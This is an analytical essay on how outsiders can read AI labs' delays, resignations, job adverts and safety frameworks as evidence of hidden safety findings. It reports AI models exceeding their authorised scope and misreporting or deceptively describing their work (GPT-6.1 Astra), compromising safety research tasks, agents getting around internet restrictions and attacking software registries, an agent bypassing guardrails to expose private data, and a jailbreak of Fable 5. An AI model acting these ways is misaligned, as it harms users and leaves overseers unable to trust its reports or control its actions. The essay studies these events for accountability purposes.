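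The government's motive is less certain. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* attributes the order to a "jailbreak", or way around the model's safeguards, although many people assumed that the United States wanted to keep the model's advantages for itself. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly raised the jailbreak with the government, and Anthropic had disputed how serious it was. Anthropic also believed that a jailbreak lay behind the order, but said that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find too. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July. One would expect the reversal after 19 days if Anthropic was right, but also if it had fixed a real weakness.

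Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs. The analysts thought Anthropic had reported these declines quietly under a reassuring headline. An outsider who read the system card after the withdrawal might well have taken one of these declines as the reason, but neither was. The analysts found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so a bad result in a system card is too common to explain a withdrawal by itself.

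### The two Astra models

OpenAI said it delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out a "critical" level of danger. That describes an inconclusive result rather than a bad one. OpenAI released the model in September. The dates alone don't show whether further tests were reassuring or whether OpenAI had added enough safeguards to release a model it still considered dangerous. The terms of access and the system card are more likely to show which.

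On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also mentioned how the model reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal gave a stronger account, reporting that the model had behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and had not always disclosed accurately what it had done.

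Jain's quoted words would fit a model that lost track of its actions and described them confusingly, while "deceptive" suggests something worse. That word may still be OpenAI's own, because Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* attributes the finding of more deception to Jain's interview with the Journal. Moon (2026) also used "deceptive" in the headline *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. All these articles rely on what OpenAI told a few newspapers, so they amount to roughly one source. Readers can treat the problems with scope and reporting as confirmed, but they need the test results to judge how much deception there was.

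Other events that week could have given OpenAI another motive for the cancellation. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due later in the week. A rival's launch and a developer conference are both reasons to release a model, so they don't explain a cancellation well. A more plausible motive is a court case in which Florida's attorney general had asked for OpenAI to be stopped from deploying new models without outside safety checks. But that case would have worried OpenAI most if the model had failed its tests, so it adds to the safety explanation more than it offers an alternative.

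Weak performance is harder to separate from safety in this case. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports Jain as saying that the model had improved on "laziness", its tendency to give up on difficult tasks. So it was not simply a worse model. OpenAI also planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, which makes more sense if the problem was its behaviour rather than its ability. But an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so OpenAI could have cancelled the release for commercial reasons and still have been truthful about what it found.

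### What would confirm Meta's explanation for Muse

Meta released Muse, an AI agent that can send emails and make payments for its users, on 8 September 2026. Vishal Shah, a vice president at Meta, told Reuters that the company had delayed the release in April to make the product more secure, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). A week after the release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta had held Muse back "for several months to focus on safety and security". In the post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) prints in full, he argued that each lab could set a safe pace by itself. He used the delay as his example, so he had a reason to present it favourably.

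Earlier reports of Meta's plans fit his account awkwardly:

- In May, Meta was aiming for a launch nearer the end of the year, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI agent plans reportedly include an OpenClaw competitor*.
- In June, it planned a wider US launch in July, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Hatch AI agent could cost up to $200 a month*. (Hatch was Meta's internal name for Muse.)
- In August, internal documents put the launch within several weeks, according to The Information's *Meta Plans to Launch ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks*.

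Muse was therefore released earlier than the plan reported in May, but later than the one reported in June. The accounts could all be true if Meta postponed an April launch to the end of the year and then brought it forward. But the evidence for an April delay comes from Meta, which gave it afterwards.

The product also seems to have been unfinished in May. Engadget reports that Meta was testing it with Anthropic's models instead of its own and on simulated versions of services such as DoorDash. An earlier version of the Reuters story, published by NDTV as *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, included model performance as well as safety, security and privacy among the minimum requirements Muse had to meet.

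A launch plan from before April with a date on it would be the best confirmation. Meta could also publish the security faults it found and fixed during the extra months, or the minimum standard it had set, if it could show it had written the standard beforehand. Testimony from an outside evaluator who had tried both the earlier and later versions would also help.

The faults that remained are weaker evidence. In the week of the launch, a Meta employee reported that Muse had got around its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. By November, Reuters had seen more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Some employees had received bank balances that were not theirs. One found that Muse had read her messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and a colleague traced this to a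 default permission to see notifications on Android phones. Reuters reproduced the Signal problem with help from Signal's staff. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said the model had made up the details in many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts.

A company can fix many faults in several months and still miss some, so these failures don't prove that Meta invented its reason for the delay. But a review lasting months ought to have covered default permissions. Security was probably one reason, though nothing public shows that it was the main one.

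### When a release comes quickly

People also infer safety problems from releases that seem rushed. Fixing a serious problem takes time, so a quick release makes it less likely that the lab found one and chose to fix it first. It is more likely that the lab tested too little to notice a problem, or noticed one and released the model anyway. A quick release may also be harmless, for example if the model is a small upgrade of one the lab has already tested thoroughly.

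In July 2026 some outside testers said labs were giving them far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that testers often had to share a single capped connection to the model, so they couldn't make up for the lost time by running more tests each day. Good tests had also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

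A short testing period mainly makes a clean result weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose one of Tarn's models does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, and outside testers can make 100 runs a day. They have a 26% chance of seeing the behaviour in three days and an 88% chance in three weeks. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had this fault should lower that estimate to 43% after a clean three-day test, or to 11% after a clean three-week test. Even three weeks of testing can miss rarer behaviour. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records occurred in about one run in 23,500, and at that rate three weeks of testing would have only about a 9% chance of revealing one.

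Giving outside testers little time doesn't show that a lab found a problem, or even that its own tests were short, since its staff may have worked on the model for months. The complaint also may not apply to every lab, because Axios did not say which ones had cut the time. Anthropic says that government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The dispute over a jailbreak still arose almost immediately, even though that testing lasted much longer than a few days.

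Readers can't rely on testers to complain when they get too little time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Release dates may also matter less as models become more capable. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so anyone who waited for a release date would have looked too late.

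### What a pause costs

A pause is a costly signal only if the lab gives up more than it gains. Suppose stopping a training run costs a lab called Tarn $50 million of progress a week, but it can earn $35 million a week by using the idle chips to serve customers. The pause then costs $15 million a week. If looking careful is worth $20 million a week to Tarn because it is fighting a lawsuit, it would profit from the pause even if it had no safety concern.

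At the end of September, OpenAI had also paused some of its training, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Asianet Newsable describes the pause as covering the company's most advanced models, while NDTV Profit refers to "some capable models", which implies that other training continued. OpenAI meanwhile improved its monitoring to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. Neither account gives the cost of the pause or explains how an outsider could confirm it. Customers can't see whether a lab's chips are training a new model or answering questions, so without electricity records, an inspector or staff testimony, outsiders have to take a training pause largely on trust.

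A cancelled release is easier to check. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could see in October whether GPT-6.1 Astra was available, though not whether OpenAI's own staff were using it. OpenAI announced the cancellation of its October launch on the eve of its developer conference, the same day Anthropic released a new model. It also told future customers that its newest agent misreported its own work. OpenAI had some reason to look cautious, with a Senate hearing days away and a court considering limits on its releases, but it could have done so without being so specific. The cancellation is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI thought the fault was real.

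Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, but the attention the model received on Wall Street must have made up for part of the loss. The suspension of Fable 5 was also expensive, but outsiders can't infer anything about Anthropic's caution from it, because Anthropic had no choice. Nor can they infer anything about Alphabet's caution from the fall in its share price, which resulted from a model that fell short.

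### First guesses and later explanations

Safety was at least part of the stated or likely reason in most of these cases, but it causes a smaller share of delays than they suggest. Labs volunteer flattering reasons and leave reporters to uncover the others, as happened with Gemini 3.5 Pro. In the example of 46 late models, safety findings delayed six. If the labs announce the reason for five of those six, and reporters uncover the reason for only ten of the other 40, safety accounts for a third of the explained delays but only 13% of all delays.

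| Case | First public guess or explanation | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, not generally released in April | Its hacking abilities made it too risky to sell widely | Anthropic released a model of the same class with new safeguards in June, which fits |
| Fable 5, withdrawn in June | The US wanted to keep its advantages at home | The government reportedly acted over a jailbreak, whose seriousness Anthropic disputed |
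| Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June date | It was hours from launch and ahead of its rivals | Insiders blamed weak coding, and analysts thought Google might have shelved it |
| GPT-6 Astra, held back in August | OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of danger | OpenAI released it in September |
| Muse, released in September | Press reports gave changing launch dates and no safety reason | Meta said it had delayed the product for security, without publishing proof |
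| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September | Headlines blamed deceptive behaviour | OpenAI's quoted words concern exceeding its authority and reporting its work poorly |

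## Hiring, departures and interviews

A sudden departure from a lab, like a delayed model, makes people suspect that somebody inside has seen something alarming. The best-documented mistake of this kind began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, sat on the board and had helped to organise the dismissal. Many people thought the board's explanation had to be incomplete, and "What did Ilya see?" became a popular question online.

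### Sutskever and Q*

Within a week of the CEO's dismissal, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of them described a project called Q*, in which a model had learned to solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. Its sources also described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances, so the popular theory that a discovery had caused the dismissal went further than the report.

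The timing of Altman's dismissal supported the theory that a discovery caused it, but how strongly depends on what counts as a discovery. The day before, Altman told a summit that he had been in the room for a major advance four times in OpenAI's history, most recently in the previous couple of weeks. If such advances came only four times in eight years, the chance of one falling in the fortnight before an unrelated dismissal was about 2%. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 50, which would raise an observer's belief in the theory from 5% to above 70%. But a lab with hundreds of researchers nearly always has some recent result that excites or worries part of the staff. If half of all fortnights contain such a result, the ratio is only 2 and the observer's belief rises to about 10%. People who decided after the dismissal what to count as a discovery were unknowingly using this lower ratio.

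The research advance was probably real. Altman's remark at the summit is consistent with it, although he had a company to promote, and OpenAI's later reasoning models became very good at mathematics. The claim that the advance led to the dismissal has much weaker support.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. WilmerHale found that the board's decision to remove Altman arose from a breakdown of trust between them, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also concluded that the board's original public statement accurately described its reasons. Taken alone, the summary is only moderate evidence, because a committee of OpenAI's new board commissioned the review, the same board expressed full confidence in Altman, and, as OODA Loop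 (2024) noted, OpenAI did not publish the report itself.

Better evidence came from people with less reason to protect Altman, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. Helen Toner, a safety researcher who had voted for Altman's dismissal while on the board, described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026). Her concerns included Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Courthouse News reports that she also thought safety had lost priority as OpenAI became more commercial. A safety researcher defending an unpopular vote would have had good reason to mention a frightening discovery if one had prompted the vote. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman told it (quoted in The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

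In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so a discovery made a few weeks before the dismissal cannot explain the plan. He said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman, and he got his chance when several directors left for various reasons. He sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. At the trial he confirmed that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

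Much of what Sutskever had seen was screenshots. He said that most or all of those in his memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. One section concerned whether Altman had lied about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, and that he had not asked the lawyer whose opinion was in dispute. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". On this point he was relying on somebody else's report, although outsiders had assumed that a chief scientist on the board must know the facts directly.

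Safety did play some part. Murati testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed approval from the company's deployment safety board, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* adds that the release of GPT-4 in India was one of the board's red flags. Both reports are compatible with WilmerHale's finding if the directors objected mainly to being misled about safety procedures, regardless of what those procedures would have found. Murati also complained more broadly that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

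Some doubt remains because Sutskever told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a reason not to describe anything that would frighten its investors or regulators. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the case concerned OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, so the verdict does not settle why the board acted. The testimony about the board's motives is more relevant, and it agrees well with the one-line reason the board gave on the first day.

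### When silence after leaving meant nothing

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. That month the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused, or who later broke the promise, risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade anyone who signed it to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not know which former employees were bound by it.

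Terms like these make a leaver's silence almost useless as evidence. Suppose that 30% of leavers have seen something seriously wrong. Without restrictions, half of them say so publicly, and 5% of the other leavers criticise the lab too. A leaver's silence then lowers the probability that they saw something seriously wrong from 30% to 18%. If the threat to their shares cuts those rates to 5% and 0.5%, silence lowers the probability only to 29%.

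Speaking out despite such terms is unusually good evidence that a person is sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign even though he expected to lose his shares. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms, said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and released most former employees from the promise.

Silence since then has been somewhat more informative, but people who have left still have reasons to keep quiet. Confidentiality agreements still cover technical findings. Many former employees still own shares that would lose value if they caused a scandal, and most will want to work in the same small industry again. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had left, he answered that he had a big new vision that suited a new company. The answer is believable because he did start one, but he had $7 billion at stake and might have said the same whatever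 his real reason was.

### What leavers saw and what they predict

Public resignations have since become common. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with an essay in The New York Times. She objected to the company's plans to put adverts in ChatGPT, which she feared would give OpenAI a reason to influence users in ways nobody understood, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. In the same week Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter that gave no reason for going. Hitzig's complaint is specific enough to follow up, since anyone can check whether ChatGPT shows adverts. Sharma wrote, in the letter quoted by CNN, that he had "repeatedly seen" how hard it was to let values govern actions. He could have meant a suppressed test result, a dispute over a deadline, or ordinary disappointment with the job.

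Three researchers then explained their departures publicly within five days of each other in September:

- Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had trained models there and, before that, at OpenAI.
- Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, published an essay on 11 September.
- Josh Engels, who had left Google DeepMind's safety team about three weeks earlier, posted a statement on 12 September.

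Benton and Engels both moved to METR. Their statements, like those of February, mix things the writers observed with things they expect.

| Leaver | Reports from inside | Judges or predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hitzig | OpenAI was exploring adverts in ChatGPT | Adverts would reward manipulation of users |
| Sharma | Values often failed to govern actions (no example given) | The world is in peril |
| Coxon | Executives and senior researchers are more fearful in private than in the press | Neither company is acting responsibly |
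| Benton | Many former colleagues are terrified of what they are building | AI could permanently disempower humanity within a few years |
| Engels | Nothing specific about DeepMind's models | There is a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years |

None of the September statements, as published or quoted in the press, reveals an unpublished safety finding. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) cites only incidents that the labs had already made public. Benton also writes that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He offers this as an argument for outside checks, and it would be just as good an argument if nothing had happened, so it shouldn't be read as a hint about Anthropic. The closest he comes to inside information is his opinion that Anthropic's lack of an incident as severe as the Hugging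 Face attack is "partly a matter of luck". A list of Anthropic's near misses would show whether he is right.

Coxon's claim about private fear is more useful because it describes the lab, and other people can confirm or deny it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him while still working there, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, adds that Hubinger sincerely puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. This is good evidence that some senior safety staff are afraid.

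However, their fear is weak evidence of a hidden finding. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and described a similar danger to NPR in the same week. If people can reach this view from public information, an insider could hold it without having seen anything secret. The fact that those who left haven't revealed a finding doesn't show that there was none either, because confidentiality agreements would probably have kept them from describing it.

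Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep), and that he no longer gained from anything that raised Anthropic's valuation. Giving up that money is evidence that he was sincere. But a researcher persuaded by general arguments about AI would have given up just as much as one who had read an alarming test report, so an outsider can infer little from his sacrifice about whether Coxon had seen such a report.

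Press coverage made some of these statements harder to use. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) appeared in Fortune under a headline about what Coxon "saw in 3 years of working at the lab". Those three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*), and Coxon had mainly reported other people's opinions. Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'* attributed Coxon's career and several of his accusations to Benton, so someone who relied on it would have believed that a member of Anthropic's safety team had accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Benton's own essay is milder and states that the problem "is not about one particular company". People who leave usually publish their statements in full, so there is little reason to rely on a summary.

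### How many people leave anyway

Whether a cluster of departures is alarming depends on how many people leave in an ordinary month. If four labs each employed 100 safety researchers and 15% of those researchers left every year, there would be 60 departures a year, or slightly more than one a week. If the researchers decided independently, two or more would leave in about a third of all weeks. Benton and Engels left roughly a week apart, which would be unremarkable at that rate.

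The labs don't publish turnover figures for their safety teams, so the 15% is a guess, but people in the industry change jobs often. In June 2026 Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers within days, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the architecture behind ChatGPT, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic. Labs were competing fiercely for such people at the time, so these two departures are weak evidence of a scandal at DeepMind.

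The direction in which staff move between labs is also ambiguous evidence. The investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Worry about safety at OpenAI and DeepMind would produce such ratios, but so would the appeal of a smaller, fast-growing company with attractive shares to offer.

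Where employees go after leaving a lab can help show why they left. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and went to work at a non-profit. He probably accepted lower pay, and worry about AI explains his choice better than it explains Shazeer's move from one large developer to another. But if Engels had been worried mainly about something he had seen at DeepMind, he could have got away from it by joining a rival lab. Because he turned down the rivals too, outsiders have more reason to think his concern was with the whole industry, which is also what he wrote.

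A lab's history of public resignations also matters. According to Fortune (2026), earlier ones had mostly been aimed at OpenAI, and Anthropic had largely avoided them. A public rebuke from an Anthropic researcher was therefore rarer than one from an OpenAI researcher, and deserved more attention.

The three September statements were not independent. Benton wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more immediately, and Engels posted a day after Benton. Benton's and Engels's decisions to leave are closer to independent, because both had left before Coxon resigned. Even so, they worked on similar problems, followed the same public incidents that summer and went to the same employer. An observer could reasonably count all three cases as somewhat more than one signal, but well short of three.

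### Job adverts

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In February it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post. People watching only Anthropic would have seen another safety specialist leave, without seeing that he had taken a senior job elsewhere.

Altman said that the appointment would let him "sleep better tonight". Executives say this sort of thing when they welcome a new colleague, and he would probably have said it whether or not a test result had been worrying him.

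A job advert shows that a company has a need and intends to spend money on it, but rarely shows what created the need. A lab may advertise for a safety specialist because it has found a danger, because the last specialist left, because a new law requires reports, or because every department is growing. Suppose 20% of labs have found something worrying about biology. If 40% of those labs advertise for a biosecurity expert within the year, and 25% of the others do too, an advert raises the probability that a lab has such a finding from 20% to only 29%.

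Details can make an advert more revealing. If Tarn, the imaginary lab, advertises for "a researcher to extend our biosecurity evaluations", the advert shows that it already runs some. If it advertises for a contractor to start on Monday and investigate misuse by customers with laboratory access, an incident probably prompted the advert. Outsiders can save adverts before the company takes them down and compare them with later ones for the same job.

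Job adverts also affect how readers should interpret later omissions. A lab that advertises for a large biology testing team, which is not alarming in itself, is more likely to have biology results to publish later. If its next system card still has no biology section, the omission deserves more suspicion than it would have without the advert.

### Claims, hints and refusals in interviews

Executives and researchers reveal most when they make specific claims that others can check. On 9 September, Huo said on NPR that independent researchers were alleging further escapes by OpenAI's agents that the company had not disclosed. Two days later, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. The agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages, according to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026). Outsiders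 could examine the packages, so this claim did not depend on anyone's reputation. But the claim left open whether OpenAI had known about the attack and said nothing, or had missed it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a less checkable claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September. He argued that AI development was moving too fast, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He wrote that this "is starting to happen across the industry". Amodei has inside knowledge only of Anthropic, so he was also inferring what was happening at other labs, though from better information than most people have. "Starting" could also mean anything from slightly faster programmers to a mostly automated laboratory. An auditor could check the claim for Anthropic if it came with figures for how much research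 the company's models did without help and how quickly that share was growing.

A reader applying George's indirect method, from the study of wartime propaganda, would consider several explanations for the essay. Amodei may have seen internal results that frightened him. He may have been preparing the ground for regulation, or answering Coxon, who had resigned four days earlier. The essay's three-step plan included giving independent auditors the same access to models as employees have, and a plan like that usually takes more than four days to prepare. Drafts from before 8 September would rule out Coxon's resignation as the reason he wrote the essay, and internal measurements from the same weeks might show whether a new finding prompted it.

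Refusals to answer are mostly uninformative, because companies refuse so often. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded when NPR asked about Coxon's accusations, but companies usually avoid public arguments with former employees, so a lab with nothing to hide would probably have done the same. OpenAI also declined to comment on Q* in 2023. Anyone who took that as confirmation of the whole story would probably have been right that the project existed, but the refusal was poor evidence for it, and there was no sign that the project had caused the dismissal.

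At his deposition in October 2025, Sutskever followed his lawyer's instruction not to put a value on his OpenAI shares. Seven months later he told the court that they had been worth about $5 billion in November 2025. His refusal had given little indication that the sum was so large, because his lawyer had objected on grounds of privacy and relevance, which would have applied equally to a small sum, and she had objected to many other questions. A refusal is more informative when the speaker has been answering freely and declines to discuss one subject, as would be the case if Tarn's chief executive discussed cyberattacks in detail but wouldn't discuss biology.

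Changes of wording are useful if the same speaker is addressing the same audience on the same question. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" in its risk report meets that standard better than anything in an interview, because the company chose both phrases for successive assessments of the same risk. Executives' warnings are harder to compare. Benton points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said years earlier that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When one of them calls the danger grave in 2026, he is repeating a view he already held publicly. Amodei's call for a slower pace deserves more explanation, because slowing down would require a sacrifice.

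### Are the warnings knowledge or marketing?

Labs may warn about AI because their staff know how dangerous it is, or because warnings are good for business. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Strict rules might burden smaller competitors more than the leading labs. A reputation for caution also helps with recruitment. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had benefited most as engineers avoided companies they considered reckless.

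Some of the evidence is hard to explain as marketing alone. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 over its priorities, before chatbots were a large business. By 2026, Hubinger had worked on these dangers for almost a decade, starting, in Benton's words, "long before there was money to be made". Coxon, who had just given up his shares, said the warnings were not a marketing stunt. He also said that executives tone down their fears for the press, whereas a marketing campaign would probably exaggerate them.

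A company's warnings can be self-interested even when its employees are sincere, because management can decide which of them to put in front of reporters, and when. An executive may believe that AI is dangerous and also know that saying so will help to sell shares.

Amodei's essay is a good test because a slower industry would suit Anthropic whether he is frightened or protecting a lead. Even if he is frightened, he needs rivals to slow down too, since they could overtake a company that stopped alone. Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitment to pause also fits both motives. A frightened company might give up a promise to stop alone because it thought the promise was useless, and a self-interested one might do so because keeping it was expensive.

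Actions that require a lab to give something up, regardless of what its rivals do, would help distinguish the two. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for an agreement. This commitment is weak evidence until its terms are known, especially whether Anthropic can redact what the evaluators publish.

Private records would help more. Musk's lawsuit made public memos, text messages and sworn testimony that showed what OpenAI's directors had worried about privately. If Anthropic's internal messages from the months before the essay showed executives discussing the same dangers in stronger terms, Coxon would be right about the executives. If the messages dealt mainly with how the warnings would affect customers and the share sale, the sceptics would have the better case.

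## How labs act on their reading of rivals, and what could replace guessing

Misreading a lab's silence may lead a journalist to print an unfair headline, but it may also lead a rival lab to change its own safeguards, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let other developers' conduct affect the precautions they take.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerously capable system "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. The clause soon drew criticism,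 according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI can confirm some of this from outside. Once a rival's model is on sale, OpenAI's staff can test what it can do and which requests it refuses, but they cannot see how the rival monitors its customers or protects the model against theft. If the rival has not yet released the model, they can see almost nothing.

The promise to stay more protective would prevent a race to the bottom if labs could measure each other's safeguards accurately. Suppose Tarn and a rival both start with safeguards worth 100 points and follow a similar rule. Each can see only 80% of the other's safeguards and sets its own 5% above what it sees. Tarn drops to 84, the rival then drops to about 71, and Tarn drops again to about 59, while each believes it is the more careful of the two. OpenAI's duties to confirm and announce would make this decline slower and easier to notice.

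Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without an announcement. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers how much risk other developers' models already pose, including "any public evidence of the safeguards" on them. OpenAI does not attach the same conditions to this routine comparison. If a rival publishes little about its safeguards, OpenAI's own could look more adequate than they are.

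The framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for hacking and still linked to the company's announcement of the April 2025 version. Developers often leave weakened commitments out of their changelogs, so when a new version appears, readers will need to compare the rival clause word for word.

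Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in what Williams and Freund call the most significant update yet to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy's July 2026 version contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require Anthropic to delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

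| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes its lead is significant |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
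| One competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic admits that it often "will not have enough information" to tell whether one of these situations applies. Both promises to delay require positive evidence, so Anthropic is free to continue when it doesn't know. If it thought there was a 70% chance that it was well ahead, it would hardly have the "clear evidence" that the promise requires. A competitor could therefore release Anthropic from a duty to delay by hiding how far behind it is.

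The promise to match careful competitors is even harder to trigger, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them. If there were five, and it had an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence about each, it would have only a 33% chance of getting it about all five. A competitor's public products show only the minimum it can do. Judging Anthropic by its products in the summer of 2026, for example, would have missed Model 2, which it was using heavily in-house.

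Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, so readers can't infer that it will continue whenever these promises don't apply. Readers may also learn from its risk reports how it sees its rivals. If Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies continuing partly because its own contribution to it is small, its report must cover what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards and how that affected the decision. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

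Google DeepMind considers rivals when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though it has no separate clause about them. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that if other public models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", its own model probably adds little risk. Google DeepMind may also accept its protection against theft as adequate if that protection matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models.

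Google DeepMind's staff can test rivals' public models, but rivals' security is among the hardest things to judge from outside. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not promise in this passage to announce that it has relied on a comparison with another developer, or to stay safer than that developer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

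### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

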